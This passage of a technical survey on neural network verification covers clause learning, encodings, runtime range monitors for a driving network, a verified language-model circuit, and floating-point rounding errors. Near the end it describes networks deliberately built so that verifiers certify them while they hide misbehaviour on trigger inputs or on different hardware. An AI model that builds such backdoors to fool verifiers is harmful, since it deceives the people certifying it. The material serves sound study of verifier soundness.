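The input (0, 0) violates the learned clause because the weighted sum of q is −1 there. The output is −2, so excluding this input does not remove a counterexample.

Branch-and-bound tools now use the same information. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) turn each finished part of the search into a linear constraint. If the verifier has proved the property when neurons 1 and 3 are both in their zero phase, it adds a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1, where a₁ and a₃ are the neurons' big-M variables. This tightens the relaxation in the rest of the search, even before the verifier has split either neuron. The method also removes neurons from each constraint where possible, since a constraint on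 fewer neurons rules out more cases.

Reusing clauses for a different query takes more care. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) passes clauses from one query to later ones and proves this safe when the later query refines the earlier one. For robustness, a clause learned at a radius of 0.02 still holds at 0.01, because the smaller region lies inside the larger one. Reusing a clause learned at 0.01 for a radius of 0.02 could hide a counterexample. During the later query, a SAT solver checks every part of the search against the inherited clauses. *PICID* (2025) describes a verifier that derives each clause directly from a proof that the current phases are contradictory, and stores a proof with the clause.

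### What clause learning gained

Duong and colleagues tested NeuralSAT on 60 robustness questions they had chosen to be hard, allowing 1,800 seconds for each. The full version proved 58, while a version that never restarted its search proved 38. On a restart, NeuralSAT drops all its guesses but keeps the learned clauses, so it can try the neurons in a different order without revisiting combinations of guesses it has already ruled out. Both versions learned clauses, so the comparison measures the effect of restarts and does not isolate the effect of clause learning. The branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN, which at that time learned no clauses, proved all 60.

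In the largest network Duong and colleagues tested, which has 62,464 neurons, a learned clause involved 16 neurons on average. They point out that such a clause can exclude 2^62,448 phase combinations. That is 1 in 65,536 of all combinations, and many of those would never have come up, because bounds already fix most neurons in a typical question.

By 2025 the tool had caught up. In *NeuralSAT*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer ran it on the 2024 verification competition benchmarks with a limit of 500 seconds per question.

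| Verifier | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, tuned for each benchmark | 1,298 | 982 | 88.8% |
| NeuralSAT, 2025 version | 1,296 | 981 | 88.7% |
| NeuralSAT, 2024 version | 1,201 | 973 | 84.7% |
| α,β-CROWN, default settings | 892 | 954 | 71.9% |

NeuralSAT used the same settings throughout, whereas α,β-CROWN's developers had adjusted about ten parameters per benchmark. The improvement over the 2024 version came from two changes unrelated to clause learning. For networks with many outputs, NeuralSAT now uses a less precise relaxation that needs less memory. For small networks, it first tries to solve the whole problem as a mixed-integer program.

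NeuralSAT left about 290 questions open, about 200 of them in one benchmark, Cora. Each of the four configurations settled 158 of Cora's 360 questions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) list the same code version for NeuralSAT, so it seems to have changed little since.

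### SART and the number of binary variables

The methods above reduce the number of phases the solver has to try. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) instead reduces the number of 0-or-1 variables in the encoding, using the direction in which the solver is pushing the output.

Suppose the solver is minimizing an output that includes the term 2y, where y is a ReLU output in the last hidden layer. Lowering y lowers the output, so the solver lowers y to the larger of 0 and x, which is the true ReLU value. The upper limits on y, and the binary variable a in them, are unnecessary. If the term is −2y instead, the solver raises y to the top of the triangle unless the binary variable prevents it. When the solver maximizes the output, the two cases swap. Over both directions together, each unstable neuron in the last hidden layer therefore needs one binary variable instead of two. For one direction alone,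 the number of variables saved depends on the signs of the weights and ranges from none to all.

Earlier layers do not allow this, because their values appear in constraints that must hold exactly, not in the quantity the solver minimises. LayerABS, a verifier by Xu and colleagues, works around the restriction by computing bounds layer by layer and treating each layer in turn as the last. The tighter bounds then fix the phases of more neurons in later layers. LayerABS first tries the relaxation for the whole network, then an exact encoding of only the last two layers, and finally an exact encoding of every layer.

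The table shows how many of the 100 handwritten digit images for each network remained undecided after 2,000 seconds. A 5×50 network has five layers of 50 neurons.

| Network | Whole network exact, standard | Whole network exact, SART | LayerABS, standard | LayerABS, SART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×50 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| 5×80 | 24 | 22 | 18 | 17 |
| 6×100 | 38 | 36 | 17 | 17 |
| 9×100 | 48 | 45 | 17 | 16 |
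| 10×80 | 27 | 26 | 12 | 10 |
| 9×200 | 79 | 78 | 26 | 25 |

SART by itself settles at most three more images per network. Among questions that finished within the time limit, it cut the average time by 10% to 34% across these networks and four others. On seven questions that had been close to the limit, it was 1.3 to 2.6 times faster when the limit was raised to 20,000 seconds. The large gains on the deeper networks come from working layer by layer with relaxations, and are almost as large with the standard encoding. The encodings as printed use one constant, the larger of |l| and u, for both bounds, as in the last row of the earlier table. This excludes no valid inputs, but separate bounds would have given both columns a tighter relaxation.

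Xu and colleagues also argue that using fewer binary variables would either make the verifier incomplete or contradict the assumption that P ≠ NP. That assumption rules out an encoding that always needs only a handful of binary variables, because a solver could then try every combination in polynomial time, and the problem is NP-complete. But it does not rule out halving the number of variables from k, since 2^(k/2) also grows exponentially. Some networks do allow a smaller encoding. For example, three neurons that read the same single input and switch phase at 0, 1 and 2 have only four possible phase combinations, which two binary variables can represent. The limit is therefore best read as applying to encodings that, like SART, handle each neuron separately.

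A second theoretical result is that the maximum number of cases depends on the mix of weight signs. With 20 unstable neurons in the last hidden layer, 10 with positive and 10 with negative weights, the two directions together have at most 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 cases. With 5 and 15, the maximum is 2⁵ + 2¹⁵ = 32,800. Xu and colleagues say they have no experiments showing that balanced networks are easier to verify.

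### When a complete verifier runs out of time

Branch and bound, NeuralSAT and LayerABS are all complete given unlimited time. In practice every run has a time limit, and a verifier that reaches it returns "unknown" or "timeout". The 2023 tests of NeuralSAT included 683 questions, 94 of which no tool had settled.

Extra time often helps little. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with several time limits on networks that training had not made easy to verify, and on one that it had. The table shows the share of images that remained undecided. Hybrid MILP is their own method.

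| Network | ReLU neurons | α,β-CROWN, 10 s | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 500 | 57% | 50% | 13% |
| MNIST 8×200 | 1,600 | 56% | 54% | 8% |
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,000 | 53% | 50% | 10% |
| CIFAR10 convolutional | 16,634 | 28% | 20% | 11% |
| CIFAR10 ResNet, trained for verification | 107,496 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The network with 500 neurons is far harder to verify than the one with more than 100,000, although the larger one labels only 29% of images correctly. On the smallest network, α,β-CROWN proved 40% of the images robust in its longest runs. Three other complete methods were run with a limit of 10,000 seconds. A full mixed-integer encoding also proved 40%, and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, proved 28%. The verifier nnenum proved 49%, but it took almost 5,000 seconds per image on average, about five times as long as α,β-CROWN. After attacks, up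 to 90% of the images could still have been robust.

Hybrid MILP is deliberately incomplete. It first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then computes bounds for the remaining images layer by layer. For each bound, it uses binary variables only for the few neurons that matter most and relaxes the others. This relaxation loses no counterexamples, so its proofs are valid. On the 5×100 network, it uses about 48 binary variables for each neuron in the second layer and 14 to 17 for each output. To choose which neurons get binary variables, it solves one linear program and checks how far each relaxed neuron's output lies from its true ReLU value. A neuron scores zero if the solver is already pushing it to its true value, an effect that SART also uses. Hybrid MILP took between 46 and 417 seconds per image on the four harder networks.

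Tests of LayerABS show the same pattern. A version without the final, fully exact stage is incomplete, but it proved at least as many images robust as the complete version on five of the six networks, and 86 against 75 on the largest. The incomplete version also encoded three layers exactly instead of two and limited each mixed-integer program to 30 seconds, so the missing stage is not the only difference.

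Answering "unknown" is still safer than wrongly answering "verified". The competition's 2022 scoring rules reflected this by giving no points for an undecided question and deducting 150 for a wrong answer.

A time limit can nevertheless cause a false "verified" if a program mishandles an unfinished calculation. When a mixed-integer solver stops early while maximizing a neuron's value, it has the highest value found so far, say 2, and a proved upper limit, say 3. The next encoding can safely use 3 for u. Using 2 would exclude from the search every input that pushes the neuron above 2, including any counterexamples among them.

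## Checking only inside an assumed range: a driving network and a language-model circuit

Interval propagation proves the ranges it supplies, and the guess-and-widen procedure uses the unsat core to tell whether a guessed range affected the answer. Neither helps much for networks with millions of neurons, because the proved ranges become too wide to be useful and the full formula becomes too large to solve. Researchers can still verify such a network inside an unproved range, as long as they state the range as a condition of the result.

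### A network that suggests where to steer

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied a network that Audi developed as a standby system for automated driving. The network takes a camera image and outputs the next point and direction for the car to follow. They wanted to check, among other rules, that it never suggests steering far left when the road bends right.

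The driving network is too large to encode in full, so Cheng and colleagues encoded only the last layers and let the solver choose the values that enter them. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a constraint on pixels, so they also trained a second network, the characterizer, to detect a right bend from those same values. The solver then looks for values that the characterizer classifies as a right bend and for which the driving network outputs far left.

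Letting the solver choose any values is a relaxation, so an UNSAT result would be a valid proof, but the solver finds solutions unrelated to driving. Bounds derived from the pixel range do not solve this, because they also allow images of pure noise. According to Cheng and colleagues, verification that starts from all possible images always produces counterexamples that experts reject as unrealistic.

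They therefore ran the training images through the network and used the smallest and largest value of each neuron that feeds the encoded layers as its range. If a neuron's values on these images run from −0.1 to 0.6, the solver may only assign it values in that range. The images came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes.

These ranges were often still too loose. If two neurons both range from 0 to 1 and always rise and fall together, the separate ranges still let the solver set one to 0 and the other to 1. Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons, which excludes such combinations. These limits are linear, so they fit into the mixed-integer program the solver works on.

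### Assume and guarantee

The solver proves that the rule holds whenever the entering values lie inside the recorded ranges. In the car, a run-time monitor compares the values for each new image with those ranges and raises an alarm if any falls outside. This is assume-guarantee verification, in which the proof for one component depends on an assumption that another component is responsible for.

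In the small two-input network introduced at the start, the assumed bound z₂ ≤ 1 excluded the counterexample (1, −1) from the check. A monitor would catch that input, because z₂ is 2 there. It would also raise an alarm for (0.5, −0.7), where z₂ is 1.2, even though y₁ is 3.6 and so stays within the required limit of 5.

An alarm therefore means that the proof does not cover the input, though the output may still be correct. If there is no alarm, the proof applies. Any counterexample outside the recorded ranges would set off the monitor if it occurred on the road.

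The monitor cannot detect a mistake by the characterizer. Cheng and colleagues require the characterizer to be right on every training image and assume that it is right on all others. If it misses a right bend, the proof does not cover that image and the monitor may not raise an alarm. They therefore define γ as the probability that an image shows a right bend that the characterizer misses, and weaken the guarantee to a probability of 1 − γ. The figure 1 − γ can make the proof look stronger than it is. If 10% of images show right bends and the characterizer misses 5% of those, γ is 0.5% and the guarantee is 99.5%, although the proof covers only 95% of the bends.

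A simpler way to enforce the rule is to run the characterizer on every image and raise an alarm when it outputs "yes" and the network suggests far left. This check would catch every violation that the range monitor catches and would never raise more alarms, because the proof shows that each violation lies outside the ranges. The proof, however, establishes before the car drives that the two networks will not conflict on images that resemble the training data. The range monitor also flags unfamiliar images, on which the characterizer may be unreliable. Cheng and colleagues recommend monitoring even without formal verification, because unusual values can indicate gaps in the training data.

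### What the solver could and could not prove

The solver proved that the network never suggests far left on a right bend, provided its neuron values stay within the assumed ranges. It could not prove the stricter rule that the network never suggests going straight on a right bend. Cheng and colleagues suspect a limitation of the network itself. But the solver's candidate counterexample is a list of neuron values, and there may be no image that produces them. Without an image to test, the stricter rule remains undecided.

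For some conditions the method failed earlier. A characterizer trained to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. A network that only has to output a direction tends to drop unrelated information in its last layers, so the values there may no longer show whether another car is nearby.

The study reports no solving times, so it gives no measure of the speed gained. The practical alternative was no proof at all.

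*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) later applied a similar idea to ResNet18, an image classifier. It formally checks only the final linear layer, which turns 512 values into scores for 10 labels, and only inside chosen regions of those values. A region built around correctly classified images had fewer violations of every rule than the other region tested. The result for the same network therefore depends on the region chosen.

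### How often monitors fire

A conditional proof is of little use if its condition often fails. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports that monitors of this kind, run on a vehicle on a laboratory race track, could raise false alarms on around 1% of images. Cheng calls this unacceptable for automated driving. The best ordinary monitor had a rate of 0.62%, which is about one false alarm every five seconds if a camera delivers 30 images a second and the false alarms are spread evenly.

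Cheng reduced the rate of false alarms to 0.125%, or one about every 27 seconds, by widening the recorded ranges. For each training image, interval propagation computes how far the monitored values can move under a small perturbation, and the ranges grow to include these movements. An image that differs from a training image by no more than this perturbation can then never trigger an alarm. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Some other monitors had no false alarms but hardly ever raised an alarm.

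These monitors were not attached to a proof. If they had been, the solver would have had to run again on the wider ranges, and a rule that held inside the old ranges might have failed inside the new ones. Tighter ranges make rules easier to prove but cause more alarms.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, describe a monitor that records separate ranges for each label a classifier can predict, so it never rejects an image used to build it. They call the ranges converged if no further image with a known label would widen them, and after that every alarm is genuine. The driving proof has to assume something close to convergence, which no finite set of images can establish. In one test on handwritten digits, enlarging the ranges by 9% removed all false alarms, but they found that figure by examining the test results. The monitor took less than a millisecond per image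 on a laptop.

Other tests measure how many unfamiliar images a monitor accepts. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, gave a digit classifier 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors rarely rejected a digit, but they accepted many pictures of clothing because the ranges were too coarse. Splitting the training data into clusters, each with its own ranges, reduced the number of clothing pictures accepted.

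A proof about outputs still holds after such a miss. The solver has considered every combination of values inside the ranges, so the proof also covers a strange image whose values lie within them. The miss does matter for the characterizer, because nobody has checked its answers on strange images.

Most of the space inside the ranges contains no data. With 40 neurons, the ranges form a box with about 10¹² corners, far more than the number of images in any training set. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) looked for corners far from all training data and found that networks made overconfident predictions there while the monitor raised no alarm. A solver has to prove the rule in these corners too, which helps explain why Cheng and colleagues needed the limits on differences between neurons.

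Monitors can also be tuned too far towards detection. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) built *Monitizer*, a tool that compares 19 kinds of monitor. In one run, they tuned four of them on a digit classifier to detect unrelated photographs. The one that detected the photographs best would also raise a false alarm on about 30% of ordinary digits.

### Widening the range after an alarm

An alarm can also lead to a new proof. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They verified only the layers after the image-processing part of its network, using recorded ranges plus a safety margin. When driving around the track produced values outside these ranges, they widened the ranges and verified the layers again. This resembles the guess-and-widen procedure, except that a value seen on the track triggers the widening.

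The repeat proof takes little computation because the first proof already contains a range for every later layer. If the wider inputs still produce values inside the old range two layers later, the rest of the proof holds. Cheng and Yan give an example with two inputs whose ranges widen from [−1, 1] to [−1, 1.1]. In the old proof, the upper bound for a neuron in the second layer is 12. With the wider inputs, interval propagation gives a bound of 12.4, which exceeds the old one. An exact encoding of just the first two layers shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the old proof still applies.

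In four cases from the track, repeating the proof took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original time, and the property held each time. Each new proof covers only the values seen so far, and the next lap may produce values it does not cover.

### A quote-closing circuit in a language model

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) restricts the inputs themselves. It studies a language model the size of GPT-2, which predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model's 144 attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. Given a text with an open quotation mark, the model should prefer the matching mark, single or double, as the next token. Only the scores of these two marks count.

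Because attention multiplies computed values together, the original mechanism was intractable to encode at this size, so Somani changed the model in several steps:

- He started from a variant with piecewise-linear activation functions and removed its 25 normalisation steps, which involve division and square roots. This barely affected the model's prediction error on ordinary text.
- He replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose earlier tokens by their identity and position.
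- He retrained only the weights that carry the programs' output into the rest of the model, and froze everything else.
- He searched for the smallest set of connections that could do the task alone. It runs from the input through one early layer and one of the two program heads to the output.

These three connections are the circuit, and the proof is about the circuit with every other part of the model set to zero. Somani verified four properties over 1,280 prompts:

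- The circuit picks the correct mark on every prompt.
- Its choice does not change between prompts that differ only in irrelevant content.
- Each connection is necessary, because removing any one of them changes the choice on 640 prompts.
- The choice survives any change of up to 0.01 in each of the circuit's final internal values.

Only the last property covers infinitely many cases, and a simple formula can check it. The correct mark's lead over the other is a weighted sum of the final internal values plus a constant. If each value moves by at most ε, the lead shrinks by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the choice is safe exactly when the lead exceeds that product. The smallest ε that could flip any of the 1,280 choices is about 0.015.

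Fixing the prompt removes the need for search. The programs' selections become constants and exact arithmetic determines the phase of every neuron, so only a comparison of fractions remains. The whole verification took 67 seconds, with no measurable time spent in the solver. An earlier version took about 494 seconds to build the full formula for a single prompt. At that rate, 1,280 prompts would have taken more than a week.

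The proof establishes little about the full model. Somani also ran the complete modified model on all 1,280 prompts and it was always right, but he reports this as a measurement, not a proof. With both program heads removed, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 prompts, because other parts can also do the task. The work therefore explains only one mechanism sufficient for closing quotations, and Somani partly built that mechanism himself.

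### Where the 1,280 prompts came from

Somani settled on this set of prompts after failing to establish a more general claim. He first tried to find a small circuit in the model without inserting programs. In each of three rounds, he selected a circuit on one set of prompts and tested it once on a fresh set. The last round used 768 prompts for selection and 512 for the test. The quote-closing circuit, which then had 17 connections, failed on one of the 512. A circuit for a similar task, closing square and curly brackets, was right on all 512 but needed all 144 attention heads.

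He then combined the 768 and the 512 prompts into a fixed list, half with single and half with double quotation marks, and published a digital fingerprint of it so that any change could be detected. He used this same list to choose the programs, retrain the weights, select the final circuit and verify it, so correct answers on all 1,280 prompts are comparable to a perfect score on training data. The earlier circuit failed once on fresh prompts, which shows why the result may not carry over to other text.

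The solver also found a counterexample outside the list, on a very short artificial input from an older test set. Somani kept it in the published record to show the limits of the claim.

The paper is careful with its wording. The abstract states that "all claims are bounded to declared domains" and that the verified object is not the unmodified model. A later section separates what Somani verified, what he only measured and what he does not claim. The last group includes correctness outside the list or over the full vocabulary, and verification of the whole language model. The phrase "GPT-2-scale verified circuit" could still mislead a reader who sees it alone, because "GPT-2-scale" describes the model that contains the circuit, not the circuit itself.

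### Who has to show that the range holds

An image alone doesn't show whether the driving network's internal values lie inside the recorded ranges, so the car needs a monitor that checks them while it drives. The manufacturer also has to provide a safe response to the monitor's alarms, and Cheng suggests reduced functions or a cautious manoeuvre. Without the monitor, the proof depends on an unchecked assumption about the ranges, and the values could leave them without warning.

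Somani's claim needs no such assumption, because the computation covered every prompt on the list. A simple lookup can check whether a new prompt is on the list, but almost no prompt that a user types will be. Somani provides no monitor and no argument for other prompts, so anyone who relies on the circuit for them would have to justify doing so. By contrast, the driving proof extends to images that nobody has recorded yet, as long as their values stay inside the assumed ranges.

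Adding a prompt to the list takes about 0.04 seconds, after 16 seconds of preparation. Each added prompt is a new check, and the circuit may fail it, as it failed on the short artificial input.

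## Rounding errors that push true values outside the bounds

The ranges recorded for the driving network were openly assumed, but a derived bound can also become an assumption without anybody noticing, because its proof usually treats every number as exact. Most deployed networks compute in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of every operation. The sum that the device computes may therefore fall outside a range that provably contains the exact sum. If the encoding includes that range, the solver skips any input whose computed sum falls outside it, just as it would with an assumed range.

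Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes problems caused by rounding when the network runs on the device from those caused by rounding in the verifier's own calculation, which usually runs in floating point too. Integer networks largely avoid the first problem because integer addition gives the same total in any order.

### One sum in three orders

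A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ the format can hold only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives a value halfway between two neighbours, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 2⁵³ in this case. As a result, (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³, while (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ gives the correct total, 2⁵³ + 2.

A careful verifier uses outward rounding, which rounds the lower end of a range down and the upper end up after each step. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2025) tabulates the result for each order.

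| Order of addition | Computed sum | Exact sum | Range with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 2⁵³) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

In the first row, a verifier without outward rounding can take 2⁵³ as the upper bound, although the exact sum is larger by 2. In a big-M encoding, an upper bound that is too low excludes every input for which the true value exceeds it.

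Outward rounding fixes that error but not the one in the last row. There the verifier adds the small numbers first and proves that the sum is exactly 2⁵³ + 2. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but a device that adds the large number first gets 2⁵³, which lies outside the proved range. If the rule requires the sum to exceed 2⁵³, the solver returns UNSAT even though the device breaks the rule.

Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, but the order of addition matters at ordinary sizes too. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Deployed networks usually run in 32 bits, which leaves 24 significant binary digits, so adding 1 can leave a sum unchanged once it reaches about 16.8 million. The order also varies. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that fast methods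 for convolutional layers give different outputs depending on the numerical shortcuts they use, and that the common file format for networks does not fix the order of operations.

### Verified networks that failed

Jia and Rinard were the first to show that rounding can produce false proofs, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). They started from networks that a complete verifier had checked for robustness and searched for inputs almost exactly ε away from the point where the label changes. The verifier had certified some of these inputs as robust even though the network, when run, labelled a neighbour within ε differently. They also constructed networks on which a second, incomplete verifier gave wrong answers.

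Solver tolerances are another source of error. A mixed-integer programming solver computes in floating point and accepts solutions that are only approximately correct. By default, Gurobi lets a solution violate a constraint by one millionth and counts a variable within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. Suppose the big-M constraint on a neuron's output y is y ≤ u·a, where u = 1,000,000 and a must be 0 or 1. A value of a = 0.00001 then counts as 0 but allows y to reach 10 when the real neuron outputs 0, which produces spurious counterexamples.

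Solver tolerances can also hide real counterexamples. When maximising a value, the solver may stop once no change to a variable would improve the result by more than a millionth per unit. If a variable can still move by 100 million units, the solver may miss an improvement of up to 100. Such errors grow with the size of the numbers in the network.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used rounding errors to attack a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They designed networks that the verifier declared robust but that misbehaved on certain trigger inputs, and they argue that the gap between the modelled and actual behaviour can be made arbitrarily large. They were thinking of certification, in which an authority might use a verifier to approve networks from outside suppliers, who would have a reason to look for such gaps.

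### Theoretical and practical soundness

In 2025 Szász and colleagues gave the two guarantees separate names. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output of the network, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the output that the deployed network computes, whatever order of operations and precision the device uses, even if these change between runs. The range in the last row of the table is theoretically sound but practically unsound. Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis and its variants, the usual way to achieve theoretical soundness, do not provide practical soundness.

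Szász and colleagues built networks that react to the environment they run in. Such a network gives the correct label under the arithmetic that the verifier assumes, but switches to hidden behaviour when the deployed system adds numbers in a different order or uses a different precision. In an example on Szász's slides, the verifier proves that every image near a picture of a panda gets the label "panda", but the deployed network outputs "gibbon". All the well-known verifiers they tested were vulnerable to at least one such attack.

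An input triggered the fault in Zombori and colleagues' networks, so a test could reveal it by chance. In the networks here, the fault depends on which computer runs them. If the developer's machine calculates the same way as the verifier, no amount of testing on that machine will expose the fault. The experiments do not show how often networks fail this way by accident, because all the networks tested were built to fail.

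Szász's slides conclude that no existing verifier is sound for floating-point execution. Murray counts a few exceptions, including two methods in the verifier ERAN and the tool QNNVerifier, which converts a network to C. QNNVerifier is a doubtful exception because its intervals come from the arithmetic before the conversion. Szász and Murray may disagree partly about which executions a verifier has to cover. A tool can allow for ordinary rounding and still be wrong about a chip that merges a multiplication and an addition into one step.

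Szász and colleagues also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation. The number of possible orders suggests why. A program can add three numbers in three ways, as in the table, but ten numbers in more than 34 million ways. No verifier needs to try them all, however, because one classical error bound covers every order. If each addition has a relative error of at most u, the computed total of n numbers differs from the exact one by at most

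((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) × (the sum of their absolute values).

With 64-bit numbers, u is 2⁻⁵³, and the formula gives slightly more than 2 for the three numbers in the table. The resulting range runs from just below 2⁵³ to just above 2⁵³ + 4 and contains the computed sum whatever the order of addition. The drawback is that the widths of such ranges add up over the many sums and layers of a network.

### Do the errors matter only near a decision boundary?

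Murray tested the usual reply to these results, which is that rounding errors are too small to change a label unless the input lies almost exactly on the boundary between two labels. The test used a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. The certifier is also designed to overestimate how much the network's output changes with its input, and this margin might have absorbed the rounding errors.

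A simple search found 30 false certificates caused by rounding errors on each of three networks, which classify handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. But these certificates covered distances between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far below the standard radii for these networks of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. (Distance here is the ordinary Euclidean distance over all pixels.) At the standard radii, an attack on every certified test image refuted none of the certificates. As far as these tests could tell, then, rounding errors do not invalidate certificates at standard radii for ordinarily trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic.

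The distances depend on the precision. When Murray ran the same networks in 16-bit arithmetic, the distances rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009, which is still small but thousands of times larger.

Murray then changed some constants in each network. In exact arithmetic the changes almost cancel out, but in 32-bit arithmetic they leave rounding errors about a million times larger than before. The digit network still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius, and for 24 of these the search found a differently labelled image within that radius. For the clothing and photograph networks, the search refuted 204 and 370 certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9%. These counts are minimums, because the search can miss counterexamples. The refuted certificates belong to ordinary test images, so the reply fails once somebody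 else controls the weights. A certifier that uses exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals.

Even the smallest possible error in a bound can remove a counterexample when no nearby input is also a counterexample. Manino and colleagues build such cases by turning SAT problems into small ReLU networks, much as the proof that ReLU network verification is NP-complete does. An input to one of these networks is a counterexample only if each of its values is exactly 0 or 1 and the outputs exactly match their targets.

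Ordinary benchmarks provide some evidence too. Manino and colleagues translated networks from the verification competition into C code and reran the counterexamples that other verifiers had found. For 2 of 208 violated properties, none of the counterexamples (five for one property, six for the other) still worked in the C code. No such check exists for properties reported as true.

### Outward rounding inside the solver

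In 2021, Jia and Rinard wrote that users who wanted sound results had few choices, especially on accelerated hardware. Researchers have since tried four kinds of fix, each of which makes the verifier slower, limits it to smaller networks, or reduces the number of properties it can prove.

The most direct repair is to round outwards in every step of the verifier. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) does this on graphics processors with a solver called JET. JET stores every value in the network as a range and narrows the ranges in both directions, forwards from the inputs and backwards from the negated property. If the property is still undecided, JET halves the widest input range and treats each half separately. It also runs the midpoint of each box of inputs through the network to check whether it is a counterexample. If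 a box narrower than one millionth is still undecided, JET answers "unknown" unless it finds a counterexample elsewhere. JET needs no 0-or-1 variables, because it can apply max(0, x) directly to a range.

Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four verifiers on nine networks from the competition's SAT-ReLU benchmark. They switched off the attacks that most tools run before the proof search, and allowed five minutes per question.

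| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics card | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, either | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, processor, outward rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics card | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, processor | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, either | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Every wrong answer was an UNSAT for a network that has a counterexample. JET gave no wrong answers, but it found only two counterexamples and proved nothing. PyRAT lost most of its speed when rounding outward, because its CPU version has to keep switching the rounding mode. Marabou and NeuralSAT did much better, though neither guarantees that its results are safe from rounding errors. NeuralSAT's one missing answer was due to an error from the mixed-integer solver it uses.

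The experiment does not show that rounding caused the wrong answers. PyRAT's version with outward rounding ran out of time on the two networks that its graphics card version got wrong, so there is no comparison to isolate the cause. A programming error could also produce wrong answers.

Tsao and Talbot also report that, for a system of equations with sines and cosines, Gurobi returned a solution outside the range that an interval solver guarantees. The solution was off by about 0.00000000000003, far less than Gurobi's default tolerance of one millionth, and the example provides little evidence about whether a solver would miss a counterexample in a network.

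JET's ranges enclose the exact values of the network, so they are theoretically sound, but the problem in the last row of the addition table remains. The solver may still exclude a sum that the device computes by adding the terms in a different order.

### Room for rounding in the integer program

A mixed-integer program can account for the device's rounding if its encoding replaces each exact result with a range wide enough to contain the rounded one. The encoding is then a relaxation, which is safe as long as the solver's own tolerances don't cause a wrong verdict. Shifu Yang and colleagues developed such an encoding, with a tool called FMIPVerify, in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (2024).

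According to Murray, its published tests used images of digits and clothing shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, which cut the number of inputs from 784 to 49. The networks were about a tenth of the size of those in Murray's own tests.

### Subtracting the rounding error from the certificate

Murray's repair avoids search. It extends Lipschitz certification, which uses the network's margin, the amount by which the winning label's score exceeds another label's. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance in the input. If the margin at an image is greater than L·ε, no input change of size ε can eliminate it. For example, if the margin is 3, L = 8 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 2.4, so the image passes.

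Floating-point execution has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and subtracts two error terms. The new condition is

margin − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error at the image itself, and E₂ bounds it at every other point in the region. Both are necessary because the argument goes from the computed margin to the exact one at the image, then from the exact margin back to the computed one at the other point. In the example, the image still passes if E₁ and E₂ are both 0.2, but not if both are 0.4.

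The method calculates the error terms layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives and adds new rounding error. The calculation uses a bound like the one for the three numbers above, so it covers every order of addition. The method also checks that no value becomes too large for the format.

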